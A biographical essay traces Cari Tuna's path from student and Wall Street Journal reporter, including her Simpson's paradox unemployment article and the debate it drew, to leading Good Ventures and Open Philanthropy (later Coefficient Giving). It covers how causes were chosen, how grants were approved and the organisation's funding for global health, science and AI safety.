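# Cari Tuna's career, from Wall Street Journal reporter to chair of Coefficient Giving

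## Yale and The Wall Street Journal, 2004–2011

Cari Tuna (born 1985) is an American philanthropist and former newspaper reporter. She chairs the foundation Good Ventures and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and sits on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell. She was previously president of Good Ventures and of Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The money comes from her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to her official biography, Coefficient Giving's *Cari Tuna*, the couple have given away more than $4 billion since 2011.

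Tuna and Moskovitz created Good Ventures in 2011. It has no staff, so it relies on other organisations for the research behind its grants. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, is a nonprofit that researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective ones. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell. It was called the Open Philanthropy Project from 2014, became independent in June 2017 and has been called Coefficient Giving since 18 November 2025. It researches problems, makes grants and advises other major donors, some of whom pay into multi-donor funds, where one grantmaking team spends the pooled money on one problem.

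The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, is a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Tuna signed at 25, younger than anyone else in its history. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money or work does the most good. Cha (2014) counted the couple among its pioneers in a Washington Post profile, *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*. Funders in the movement usually choose a cause, such as malaria or pandemics, before they choose a charity. They judge causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how likely progress is).

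### Student reporting

Tuna earned a degree in political science at Yale and, according to Cha, spent much of her time there at the student paper, the Yale Daily News. The paper's author archive, *Cari Tuna*, shows that in the autumn of 2004 she covered the sailing team's third place at the Atlantic Coast Championships and a women's basketball team that had lost its first four games. She also wrote about a Yale study linking gambling to substance abuse, a $100,000 grant for research on nicotine receptors and depression in mice, and the digital reconstruction of a 425-million-year-old fossil.

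She continued to cover that mixture of subjects for the next year. The Yale Daily News archive still lists her early 2005 articles on a 6–1 defeat for the men's tennis team, overflowing emergency rooms during a bad flu season, the local hospital's switch to electronic records and hookah smoking in the dormitories. Later that year she reported that Yale researchers had identified a kidney protein with promise as a heart drug. She also wrote about fuel-combustion research and the annual Spring Fling concert. In her first year or so, she wrote at least a dozen articles on sport and nearly as many on science and health.

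In the autumn of 2005, Tuna covered a debate for the Yale Daily News between the candidates for alderman, or city council member, in New Haven's Ward 1. The incumbent, Rebecca Livengood, was a Yale student whom the mayor had appointed that August after her predecessor resigned. Her challenger, Nick Shalek, had just graduated and was running as an independent, though he was a registered Democrat. About 50 people attended, and the candidates took ten questions on subjects including a living-wage ordinance, recent robberies and a planned Yale cancer centre. The centre was the most contentious subject. Both candidates supported it, but Shalek saw no reason to delay it, while Livengood wanted environmental concerns and workers' needs considered first.

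The report is careful about small details. When Shalek attacked Livengood for backing a candidate for president of the Board of Aldermen, Tuna noted that Shalek had got the candidate's name wrong, and she put Livengood's denial right after the accusation. She reported Shalek's odd closing request that the Yale College Democrats, who were hosting the debate, endorse nobody. Shalek later won 431 to 373, in what the Yale Daily News called a surprise upset.

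Tuna was still writing for the paper in her last spring at Yale. Her article of 25 April 2008, *Denzel charms silliman students with 'Sexy smile'*, covered the actor Denzel Washington's visit to Silliman, a Yale residential college. All her bylines are as a reporter, and neither Cha's profile nor Tuna's official biography mentions an editing post.

Outside the university, she interned at the Star Tribune in Minneapolis and wrote a few articles for the Courier & Press in Evansville, Indiana, her hometown. According to Cha, she knew some Turkish and Arabic and was drawn to the idea of working as a foreign correspondent.

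### The Journal

She instead took a job in The Wall Street Journal's San Francisco bureau, where she covered corporate management, the California economy and enterprise technology (the software and hardware that companies buy to run their operations). She left in 2011 to work full-time on giving the money away.

Some of Tuna's management reporting ran under the heading "Theory & Practice". One column, about micromanagers, argued that bosses who deal with every detail rob subordinates of the freedom to solve problems. Another, *Corporate Blogs and 'Tweets' Must Keep SEC in Mind* (27 April 2009), looked at what happened when companies began talking to investors on Twitter, which was then new enough that she had to explain what a tweet was. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has rules about how companies disclose information.

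She built the piece around Richard Brewer-Hay, whom the auction site eBay had hired as a kind of in-house reporter and who had been tweeting informally about the company since mid-2008. During a conference call in January 2009, eBay's chief executive told investors that Skype, its internet-telephone service, had only "minimal" synergies with the rest of the business. Brewer-Hay tweeted "Watch this space". In April eBay announced plans to spin Skype off. By then the company's lawyers had started requiring disclaimers on some of his posts. Most of the around 75 tweets he sent during the next earnings call repeated executives' words verbatim. A jewellery seller who followed him told Tuna that his earlier posts had felt like Richard tweeting, not like eBay.

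She also showed that eBay was not an isolated case. Eighty-one Fortune 500 companies had public blogs, and 23 of those blogs linked to corporate Twitter accounts. Intel used neither blogs nor Twitter for investor matters, partly because it feared breaking disclosure rules and partly because it saw no reason to host its own critics. Two Texas lawyers were suing Cisco over an employee's blog. An executive at the data-storage company EMC defended Twitter, and a corporate lawyer explained what a firm should do before starting an account. The article carries a correction that Brewer-Hay tweeted the earnings call from a computer, not from his mobile phone as printed in some editions.

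This was service journalism for managers. Posner, a lawyer writing for the firm Cooley, published a summary the same day, much of it in Tuna's own words.

### The Simpson's paradox article

Her most discussed article compared unemployment in the 2009 recession with unemployment in the recession of the early 1980s. The overall American rate was 10.2% in October 2009, below the peak of 10.8% in November and December 1982, so the 2009 recession looked milder, or at least, as Tuna put it, not yet as bad. But unemployment was higher than in the 1980s recession in every education group, including college graduates, workers with some college, high-school graduates and high-school dropouts.

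Tuna took the puzzle to the American Statistical Association, which forwards reporters' questions to a list of willing experts, and several replied. The answer was Simpson's paradox, which she described in the opening paragraphs of her article as "a common but misleading statistical phenomenon rooted in the differing sizes of subgroups". The article ran on 2 December 2009, and *Simpson's Paradox* (McDonnell, 2009) reproduced those paragraphs two days later.

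The sizes matter because an overall rate is a weighted average. Write $u_i$ for the unemployment rate in education group $i$ and $w_i$ for that group's share of the workforce, with the shares adding up to 1. The overall rate is then

$$U = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_nu_n$$

If the shares stay fixed and every $u_i$ rises, $U$ must rise too. $U$ can fall while every $u_i$ rises only if workers have moved from groups with high unemployment to groups with low unemployment, as they had between 1982 and 2009. In a summary of the article, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009) quoted her explanation that there were more college graduates, who have the lowest jobless rate, and fewer high-school dropouts, who have the highest.

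Her second example was baseball, where a player's batting average is hits divided by at-bats (roughly, his turns at the plate). David Justice of Atlanta had a better average than Derek Jeter of the New York Yankees in 1995, and again in 1996. Put the two years together and Jeter is well ahead. The MAA summary gives the averages and at-bats, and from those the hits follow:

| | 1995 | 1996 | Both years |
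|---|---|---|---|
| Jeter | 12 of 48 (.250) | 183 of 582 (.314) | 195 of 630 (.310) |
| Justice | 104 of 411 (.253) | 45 of 140 (.321) | 149 of 551 (.270) |

Both men hit much better in 1996. Jeter had 92% of his at-bats that year, so his combined average is close to .314. Justice had 75% of his in the bad year, which pulls his combined average down towards .253. The gaps between the two men within each year, three points and seven points, are much smaller than the gap between the years, so the split of at-bats determines who has the higher combined average.

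Tuna gave two more examples. Traditional surgery for kidney stones had a higher success rate than the alternative for both small and large stones, but a lower one when researchers pooled the patients. Continental was more punctual than United at every airport in a comparison, but less punctual overall. Xiao-Li Meng, who chaired Harvard's statistics department, told her that the paradox was "responsible for a vast quantity of misinformation", and other experts in the article dismissed aggregate figures as meaningless.

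That last step bothered Andrew Gelman, a statistician who had answered Tuna's query with what he called a pretty lame example from an old textbook. He accepted the arithmetic but objected that the article treated the comparisons within groups as real and the overall comparison as an illusion, when for unemployment it was closer to the reverse. A small kidney stone is the same thing whichever treatment the patient gets, but college graduates in 2009 differed from those in 1982, relative to everyone else, because many more people had degrees. The workforce as a whole had not changed in that way, so Gelman thought the overall rate was the cleaner comparison.

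An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose all workers are ranked by how employable they are and divided into thirds, with unemployment of 4% in the top third, 9% in the middle and 17% in the bottom, or 10% overall. If only the top third have degrees, unemployment is 4% among graduates and 13% among everyone else. If the middle third then get degrees that do nothing for their job prospects, the rates rise to 6.5% and 17%, although nobody's chance of having a job has changed. Even if every third's rate then fell by half a point, taking the overall rate down to 9.5%, both groups would still have higher unemployment than at first, so the pattern Tuna found can appear in a labour market that has slightly improved.

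Jeff Witmer, another of the statisticians whose examples Tuna used, defended the comparison by education. He asked which situation he would choose if he did not know which group he belonged to. He would take the traditional surgery and fly Continental. In baseball he would use the aggregate and pick Jeter, since a small edge in one season could easily be luck. He would rather have been looking for work in 1982, because the odds were better then at every level of education.

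Gelman replied that this assumed Witmer would have kept his degree on the trip back to 1982, when his demographic equivalent might never have gone to college. Witmer granted that, but thought it made matters worse. He imagined someone whose father had easily got a decent job with a high-school diploma. To get the same job in 2009, the child had to spend four years in college, paying tuition and earning no wage. The unemployment rate counts father and child as equally employed and leaves out those costs.

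This is a good point about the cost of getting a job, but it doesn't show that jobs were harder to find. Witmer conceded as much in passing. He noted that if statisticians sorted workers into quarters by level of education, the shares could never change and the paradox would be mathematically impossible. The overall unemployment rate was lower in October 2009 than at the 1982 peak, so at least one of those quarters must have had lower unemployment too. The finding that everyone was worse off depends on grouping workers by diploma.

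Tuna had written that the overall unemployment rate was lower "because workers are more educated", but what a degree does remains in dispute. If college makes people more employable, she was right, because schooling had held unemployment down and conditions for workers at any given level of education had worsened. If college mostly sorts people who would have been employable anyway, the extra degrees moved workers between education categories and did little to change overall unemployment. Another participant made a related objection, that employability partly determines who gets an education, so holding education constant removes some of what is being studied. Both effects were probably at work, but neither Gelman nor Witmer tried to estimate the size of each.

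A reader who agreed with Witmer in preferring 1982, but not with his argument, gave a simpler reason. The average spell of unemployment was 16.6 weeks at the height of the earlier recession and 28.5 weeks in late 2009, while the median rose from about 12 weeks to 20. Those figures cover all unemployed people together, so a change in who goes to college cannot explain the increase in the way it could explain Tuna's figures.

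## Founding Good Ventures and choosing causes, 2010–2016

A year after the unemployment article, Tuna was still a reporter and Moskovitz was about to promise to give away most of his fortune. On 8 December 2010, the Giving Pledge announced a second group of signers in *Seventeen more U.S. families take Giving Pledge* (2010), bringing the total to 57 families. The pledge is morally but not legally binding.

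*Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that Tuna signed the Pledge that year, at 25. However, the announcement named several couples together but listed Moskovitz alone. In his pledge letter, he thanks "Cari" as a partner who shares his priorities, and he shifts from "I" to "we" when describing what they will do with the money. The Pledge's website now lists both names under 2010, in an entry titled *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna*. She was part of the promise from the start, but her name seems to have been added to the list later.

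Accounts also differ on when she left the Journal. An Associated Press interview, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy ran as *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), puts her resignation in 2010. Cha, in the Washington Post, puts it in 2011, and evidence from the time supports the later date. In *Guest post from Cari Tuna*, published on GiveWell's blog in December 2011, Tuna wrote that "about a year ago" she was still preparing to leave reporting. In *Charity on a grand scale*, a Fortune article of 20 June 2011, Loomis treated the departure as news. Issa Rice's web page on Tuna gives the end date on her LinkedIn profile as April 2011. The Associated Press probably conflated the pledge and the resignation, which were about four months apart.

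Moskovitz was running Asana, the software company he had co-founded after leaving Facebook in 2008, so Tuna took on most of the giving. He told Loomis that she would work full-time on "the philanthropy side of our world". At that point his 6% of Facebook was worth about $3 billion on paper. The couple created Good Ventures in 2011, with Tuna as president. Inside Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna* dates the Good Ventures Foundation to 2012, when the couple also set up an investment firm that donates its earnings to the foundation.

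### Why she did not follow her passions

Tuna spent her first year talking to hundreds of people in philanthropy, government and science. According to Cha, the advice she heard most was to start from something she already cared about, such as education, poverty or the oceans. Others told her to look at problems that had affected her personally. They pointed to Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million for schools in Newark, New Jersey, and to the $150 million that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had given to fight Parkinson's disease, which he has a higher risk of developing because of a gene he carries.

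She objected that donors who start from a passion don't compare it with other causes, and so end up "leaving a lot of opportunity for impact on the table". She gave the example of iodine deficiency, which researchers have linked to low IQs in children in poor countries. The remedy can be extremely cheap, but she called the topic "not a super-sexy" one, and few donors who start from a passion would choose it.

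Tuna made a broader argument to the Associated Press in 2025. She said that following a passion is a valid approach for any one donor, but that if all major donors did it, philanthropy would miss some of the biggest opportunities, especially to help the most disadvantaged people. Her argument is hard to dismiss, because very rich people's passions come from their own lives, so their giving will tend to leave the same gaps.

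Tuna had no cause of her own to give up, which helped. She told Cha that most philanthropists come from long careers in other fields with a fixed worldview, whereas she had "a blank slate" and was trying to use it as an advantage.

Tuna credits Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* with setting the couple's approach. Singer, an Australian philosopher, argues that many people in rich countries can give at little cost to themselves and ought to do so. Tuna and Moskovitz were already planning to give away most of what they had. She took from the book the idea, in words quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on her, of "doing as much good as you can" with a gift and not just some good. To do that, a donor has to rank causes as different as malaria, prisons and pandemics, and in 2011 Tuna had no way of doing so.

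### The partnership with GiveWell

She also learned of GiveWell from Singer's book, and around the same time a mutual friend introduced her to Karnofsky. Tuna dated this to about the end of 2010, and Karnofsky to 2011. She joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. That December, Good Ventures funded GiveWell's top two recommendations, with $500,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation and half as much for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. It also gave GiveWell $50,000 as a "learning grant", its term for a grant meant to teach the foundation more about a promising organisation or cause.

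Tuna tried to learn from the big foundations in the same way. In 2012, on the Gates Foundation's recommendation, Good Ventures gave $1 million to Population Services International to slow the spread of resistance to a malaria drug in Myanmar. She told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2013 that she wanted to see how major funders found ideas, vetted them and checked the results. She had also hoped to study which of their past projects had worked, but found little independent analysis, so Good Ventures also made small grants for such research.

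After a year of this, she told GiveWell that its research was at least as good as any foundation research she had seen. In June 2012, Karnofsky announced on the GiveWell blog that the two organisations would "act as a single team" wherever their interests overlapped. They would keep one list of priorities and divide the work to avoid duplication. If someone brought Tuna an idea in an area GiveWell was handling, she would pass it on without evaluating it herself. Each side kept full authority over its own money, and Karnofsky said they had resolved every disagreement so far.

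He admitted that such arrangements were unusual, possibly because they were a bad idea. A reader of the post suggested that GiveWell and Good Ventures evaluate opportunities independently and then compare results. He wrote that economists who work on lawsuits make far fewer mistakes because they have different people do every analysis twice. Karnofsky replied that one organisation could do this alone, and that GiveWell sometimes double-checked its own work and would do so more often if it had more staff. He was right that this doesn't require two organisations, but the partnership left Tuna's foundation without a separate check on the research it was paying for.

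Tuna told an interviewer much later, in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, that she had always meant the research to be available to other donors as well, which helps explain why she did not simply hire a staff. She offered GiveWell free space in Good Ventures' San Francisco office, and GiveWell's team, which had grown to ten full-time employees by late 2013, moved there from New York.

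The joint work was called GiveWell Labs. GiveWell had announced Labs in September 2011, before the partnership, because its usual research was too narrow. GiveWell had limited that research in advance to the areas where it guessed the best charities would be, while Labs could look at anything.

In August 2014, GiveWell and Good Ventures renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project. In *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, Karnofsky (2014) explained that they wanted a name that did not belong to either partner, and that the work no longer resembled GiveWell's search for proven charities serving the global poor. "Open" meant open to many possible causes and open about the work. At the time, the project was only a name, a logo and a website, and everyone working on it belonged to either GiveWell or Good Ventures.

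### From a list to four categories

Tuna began choosing causes in 2011 with a Google Doc. She added causes as she thought of them, including malaria, microfinance, marijuana policy, the arts, nuclear security and climate change, until there were hundreds. The list grew into what Cha describes as a giant spreadsheet. By late 2014 Tuna, Karnofsky and two younger researchers were working through it full-time.

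Each cause got a "shallow" investigation by one of the four. GiveWell set aside about 20 hours for each one, enough to phone a few experts and read the main papers. The researcher tried to find out what the problem was, what could be done about it and who else was working on it.

The team then judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Neglectedness matters because a newcomer's money adds less where many capable people already work. In *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune* (O'Neil, 2015), Tuna said the best causes were those where "our marginal funding" would do the most to improve other people's lives. Marginal funding is the next dollar given, so a huge problem that already has plenty of money can rank below a smaller one that has none.

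The tests can also conflict. As Tuna pointed out in the Stanford interview, a problem may be neglected because it is hard to make progress on, so neglect alone is no reason to fund it.

Causes that did well went on to a longer investigation. GiveWell planned to spend about three months on each, and its researchers spoke to as many as 50 people in the field, now looking for specific projects that might make a difference. In September 2013, GiveWell (2013) announced that it and Good Ventures were ready to go further, with "deep dives" into causes that would probably lead to grants.

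After three years, several hundred interviews and trips to Burma and Kenya, Tuna and Moskovitz had chosen four broad categories: American policy, global catastrophic risks (disasters that could set back humanity as a whole), international aid, and science. Each covered many problems, so most of the choosing happened within them. In November 2014 Tuna brought about a dozen policy experts to a Washington hotel to criticise projects she was considering funding, and criminal justice was one of the topics they settled on. The United States imprisoned a larger share of its people than almost any other country, yet had the highest homicide rate in the developed world. Tuna also saw an unusual political opening, because both parties were increasingly interested in reducing incarceration.

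O'Neil reports that by the end of 2015 the couple was also funding farm animal welfare, land-use reform, immigration policy, economic stability, and preparation for pandemics and biological weapons, and had taken an early interest in the risks of advanced AI.

### The asteroid case

Asteroids were among the first ideas the couple considered, and the team easily ruled them out. Cha puts the odds of a strike that would cause a global catastrophe at 1 in 700,000, and the odds of one as large as the strike that wiped out the dinosaurs at 1 in 100 million, but she doesn't say over what period. If these are yearly odds, the chance of a global catastrophe is about 1 in 7,000 over a century, which is small but not obviously negligible given how great the harm would be.

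The team's shallow investigation, *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (Coefficient Giving, 2013), gives better reasons for dropping the cause. NASA believed it had found every near-Earth asteroid more than 10 kilometres across, the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. It had also found 911 of an estimated 981 more than one kilometre across, or 93%, and none of those found threatened Earth in the next few centuries. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, put the remaining risk at 91 expected deaths a year. That figure is a long-run average, because nobody dies in nearly every year but a rare strike could kill millions.

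The obvious thing to fund was a $450 million space telescope that the B612 Foundation, a private group, wanted to build. Even on the very generous assumption that it would have prevented all 91 deaths every year for 20 years, it would have cost about $250,000 for each of the 1,820 deaths prevented. It would also have cost ten times what Good Ventures had given in total by the end of 2014.

An average death count leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, and Tuna told Cha that the couple wanted to consider future people too. But NASA had already found the asteroids big enough to cause an extinction like the dinosaurs', so even a donor who cared mostly about future generations had little left to fund in this area.

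According to Cha, the team concluded that "Basically, NASA has this covered," which was too strong for smaller asteroids. Congress had told NASA to find 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020, but the National Research Council thought that even finishing ten years late would take $50 million a year, and NASA was getting about $20 million. The researchers knew this, and they also listed unanswered questions, such as how reliable the damage estimates were and what it would cost to lobby for more government money.

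Governments also spent heavily on countering pandemics and biological weapons, but the team did not drop that cause. Everyone they interviewed about it agreed that more needed to be done, such as tracking disease and improving public health systems in poor countries. The interviewees also worried that new technology could make the threat worse, whereas the remaining danger from asteroids was shrinking as NASA found more of them.

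### Grants and other donors

By December 2014 Good Ventures had made 61 grants worth nearly $45 million. That was a lot for a foundation with no staff, but only about 0.6% of the $8.1 billion that Forbes estimated Moskovitz was worth. A year later the total was $77 million. Most of the increase came from a $25 million grant in August 2015 to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor households in Africa. As of late 2013, the foundation's largest grant had been $1.25 million.

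GiveWell recommended GiveDirectly. Grants through the Open Philanthropy Project totaled $15.4 million by December 2015, at most a fifth of the $77 million, so only a small part of the couple's giving had so far resulted from the years of comparing causes. Tuna expected that share to grow quickly and the project's grants to eventually reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

In April 2015 Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, and Kaitlyn Trigger, whom he later married, committed $750,000 to the project over two years. The sum was very small compared with Moskovitz's fortune, but it was the first sign that the research might be useful to other donors. The organisation began offering free advice to major donors ten years later. Tuna told O'Neil that she would rather have kept a low profile, but that she and Moskovitz gave publicly to inspire others. Singer had made a similar argument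 in the Giving Pledge's 2010 announcement, saying that people are more likely to give when they know that others do.

Tuna published notes of her conversations with experts, and in April 2013 she wrote that the Myanmar project was going more slowly than expected. But in 2013 she declined to tell The Chronicle of Philanthropy how much money Good Ventures had, and two years later she would not tell O'Neil how much the couple were putting in.

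### A reporter's habits

People who dealt with Tuna in these years often described her in terms that would fit a good reporter. Susan Urahn, an executive vice president at the Pew Charitable Trusts who had met her several times, told Cha that "she takes nothing at face value". Karnofsky said she valued honesty and directness and was often frustrated by people in the nonprofit world who flattered her and hesitated to say what they wanted. Laura Arrillaga-Andreessen, who taught courses on philanthropy at Stanford, thought Tuna brought the diligence and transparency of her journalism to the foundation. Melinda French Gates later made the same connection in Vanity Fair's *Women Making Philanthropic Strides*, and called her rigorous about looking at the data.

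Karnofsky's project depended on Tuna's money, and Arrillaga-Andreessen was her friend and mentor, so neither was likely to be harsh. The note about Myanmar is better evidence, because few new foundations would volunteer that their second-largest grant, of $1 million, was behind schedule.

Tuna told Cha that Moskovitz had "more of a natural appetite for risk than I do", and that feeling like a steward of the money sometimes made her risk-averse, which she had to consciously work against. This trait was awkward for the job she was taking on, because the Open Philanthropy Project was deliberately making bets that would often fail, in the hope that a few would succeed on a large scale, whereas GiveWell looked for charities that were close to certain to do good.

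### The criticisms of 2015

William Schambra, who directed a centre on philanthropy at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, dismissed such bets when they were meant to prevent catastrophes. He told O'Neil that calculating how many future lives a donor could save this way was "a total crock", and that hardly anyone who wasn't fixated on numbers would find that vision of philanthropy compelling.

O'Neil doesn't record a direct answer from Tuna, but some of Tuna's other remarks bear on the charge. She said that she and her colleagues didn't believe in an "objectively best cause" and were only trying to make the best bets they could. She also said they didn't agree with everything people in effective altruism said. She was conceding that the numbers are uncertain without giving up on using them. Some calculations of this kind are respectable, as in the asteroid work, because astronomers can count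 asteroids and estimate how often they hit. But the researchers themselves noted that asteroids were unusual in this respect and that risks such as nuclear war were much harder to quantify. Schambra's complaint has more force for those risks, because a small change in a guessed probability can change the ranking of causes.

Ted Miguel, who directed a research centre on global development at the University of California, Berkeley, was more sympathetic. He found the project intellectually exciting but doubted that one team could master fields as different as asteroids, American criminal justice and global health.

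The project responded by hiring a specialist once it had chosen a cause, and then trusting that person's judgement. It published 2,800 words on why it had picked Chloe Cockburn to run its criminal justice grants, and Karnofsky said that nobody could understand the grants without understanding that choice. Tuna argued in the Stanford interview that expert grantmakers are closest to the work and best placed to see the risks. This only partly answers Miguel's objection, because generalists still had to choose the causes, sometimes after 20 hours of work, before any specialist arrived. Some hires also weren't experts when they joined. When Karnofsky announced in September 2015 that Lewis Bollard would lead the grants on farm animal welfare, he wrote publicly that Bollard had only three years of work experience and that the appointment was a risk.

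## President of Open Philanthropy after its independence in 2017

By the end of 2016, Open Philanthropy had specialists leading its work on several causes and expected to keep recommending more than $100 million in grants a year, according to its *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. But it was still legally part of GiveWell, and their separation was behind schedule.

### The separation from GiveWell

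The split took effect on 1 June 2017. Fifteen people, including Karnofsky, left GiveWell for a new company, Open Philanthropy Project LLC. About nine others stayed at GiveWell but did some work for the company, which paid for their time. Hassenfeld became GiveWell's sole executive director and continued to spend 10–20% of his time on Open Philanthropy. The two organisations planned to share an office at least until the lease ended in March 2019.

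Tuna had a conflict of interest in the sale. She sat on the board of GiveWell, which was selling the project's assets, including its intellectual property, to a company she would help fund and manage. The board kept her, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld out of the discussions and the vote. It hired outside lawyers and a valuation firm, and four other directors negotiated the terms, including the price of $2.65 million. These precautions were sensible, though it is hard to say what a fair price is for a research project with only one plausible buyer.

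In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) wrote that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy would not have chosen to merge if they had first met that year. Most staff already worked on only one of the two projects. Some grantees had assumed that Open Philanthropy wanted the kind of evidence GiveWell asks for. Karnofsky also did not want Open Philanthropy's more debatable grants to damage GiveWell's reputation for caution.

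Karnofsky also explained why Open Philanthropy became a company and not a private foundation. A company could freely spend staff time on investments, such as one it had already recommended in Impossible Foods, a maker of plant-based meat. It could also recommend funding for groups that lobby, and he could imagine it backing district attorney candidates who favoured criminal justice reform. In return, its funders gave up the tax deduction on its running costs. The company also stopped filing nonprofit tax forms, although the charities that paid the grants still filed theirs.

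A five-member Board of Managers oversaw the company: Tuna, Moskovitz, Karnofsky, Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger, a former GiveWell researcher who had helped start the project. The company was independent of GiveWell but had little independence from Tuna and Moskovitz, who supplied most of the money. The other three managers either worked for the company or ran a charity that Good Ventures supported. Open Philanthropy was still kept separate from Good Ventures, partly because it hoped eventually to advise other major donors, according to an earlier governance statement preserved on the website LittleSis.

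Tuna stayed on GiveWell's board. GiveWell (2017), on a page last updated in December 2025, describes itself and Open Philanthropy as having separate staff, finances and governing bodies. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures cap their support for GiveWell's operating expenses at 20%. The cap does not cover grants to the charities GiveWell recommends, which have received much of Open Philanthropy's global health money.

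### Her title and her part in a grant

Tuna was already president of Open Philanthropy before the separation. A 2016 description of its grantmaking listed her as president and Karnofsky as executive director. When Berger became sole chief executive in July 2023, Open Philanthropy's announcement called Tuna "our President", and Berger used the same title for her in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* in February 2024. She therefore held it from 2016 at the latest until at least early 2024. By 2025 she was chair. Open Philanthropy's staff pages can mislead on this point because they give her title at Good Ventures. An older page lists her as the foundation's president, and the 2025 *Leadership* page lists her as the foundation's chair.

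Open Philanthropy explained during the GiveWell Labs years that Good Ventures made the final decision on each grant after the two partners had assessed it together. By 2016 Tuna was involved much earlier. A grant's investigator, usually the program officer in charge of that cause, gathered basic facts about cost, risks and other possible funders, then asked senior staff for permission to express "strong interest". This step was meant to spare applicants a lot of work on a grant that nobody at Open Philanthropy wanted to make. The investigator then settled the details and dealt with any doubts. Both Tuna and Karnofsky had to approve the grant before it could go ahead.

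Tuna and Karnofsky worked with Open Philanthropy's grant investigators daily and considered a grant more than once. The organization contrasted this with foundations whose boards or benefactors review grants at periodic meetings. Tuna and Karnofsky wanted few decision-makers because they thought a complicated or speculative case is harder to approve when many people have to understand it.

They also wanted to do less of this checking as they came to trust the specialists. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy described a "50/40/10 rule" for each program officer's grants:

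- For at least 50%, Tuna and Karnofsky had to understand the case and agree with it.
- For up to 40%, it was enough that they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more.
- For up to 10%, the officer could go ahead without meeting either test, after some basic checks for risks to Open Philanthropy.

A program officer could therefore spend up to half of a portfolio on grants that had not persuaded the president.

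Open Philanthropy generally did not pay grants itself. It sent a formal recommendation to the Good Ventures Foundation or to a partner such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The funder then ran its own legal checks and could refuse. Open Philanthropy conditionally approved about 200 grants in 2016, and its partners paid more than 98% of them. The exceptions were grants that the recipients had asked to cancel or postpone. Tuna's main influence over an individual grant therefore came at the sign-off, as president of Open Philanthropy, rather than when Good Ventures or another funder released the money.

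In 2021 the organisation divided its work between two chief executives. Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that he would keep the causes aimed at the very long-run future, including AI and biosecurity, while Berger would take global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice. Both reported to the board, which included Tuna. Karnofsky stepped down as co-chief executive in 2023 to work only on AI, and left the organisation in April 2024.

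By then the organisation was much larger, with about 110 staff and more than $750 million a year in giving (Berger, 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). A later version of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking description, *Our Grantmaking So Far*, replaces "Holden and Cari" with "senior staff" in the 50/40/10 rule. Tuna had probably stopped reviewing most grants personally by the time of that edit, since it would have been hard to continue at that scale.

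### Global health and science

Tuna told Stanford PACS in 2026 that for most of her time in philanthropy, her heart was in global health and development, and she spent her days on it. She once said she was optimistic about finding something better than cash transfers, but that meanwhile the couple were doing "a lot of just giving money to poor people". Akarinohon's *Open Philanthropy*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, includes the remark.

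Tuna discussed her giving with William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, at the Effective Altruism Global conference in August 2016. Three years later she gave an interview on global health to the magazine Penta. *Open Philanthropy project's Cari Tuna on funding global health* (Schultz, 2019) describes how Open Philanthropy placed much of its hope in basic science. It was funding work on a universal flu vaccine and on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

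Such research can take decades. Tuna's example of a success is the early support for David Baker, a biochemist who uses AI to design proteins, including parts of possible vaccines, and who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. She told Stanford PACS that other science grants had stalled or failed to produce meaningful results. She defended the approach by pointing to philanthropy's part in the birth control pill and the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops. Both had looked speculative, and one success of that size would make up for a portfolio of failures. These examples show that such successes are possible, but a donor can't use them to estimate how often to expect one, because hardly anyone remembers the bets that failed.

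### Artificial intelligence

Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI safety in 2015, when the field was very small. One of its early grants helped the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, run the field's first dedicated round of academic grants. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory. The grant equaled nearly a third of what Open Philanthropy expected to recommend in a year. Under its rules at the time, a grant that size would almost certainly have needed Tuna's approval. By November 2025, its funding to build up the field had passed $580 million, according to an Associated Press article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

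Tuna did not push for the work on AI herself. She told Stanford PACS that she had welcomed it from the start but had not shared her colleagues' sense of urgency. She came to share it by watching AI improve year after year and by trusting the colleagues closest to it, not through any single argument. She added that she felt no less urgency about global health, especially as major institutions had pulled back from it.

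Her account is candid, but of the two things that persuaded her, AI's progress is better evidence than the warnings of people who work on AI risk. Most of them thought the risk was urgent before they took the job, so it isn't surprising that they kept telling her so. She could see AI's progress for herself, and it vindicates the early guess that AI would matter soon, though not necessarily the grants. Berger argued in 2024 that policymakers would have responded to chatbots more slowly without Open Philanthropy's grantees. That is plausible, but he was judging his own organisation's work.

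The OpenAI grant is harder to judge. OpenAI later built ChatGPT, and Tuna now argues that philanthropy is needed because companies have very strong commercial reasons to make AI more capable and no comparable reasons to make it safe. In the Stanford interview, she did not discuss whether the $30 million had helped with safety or mainly helped OpenAI grow.

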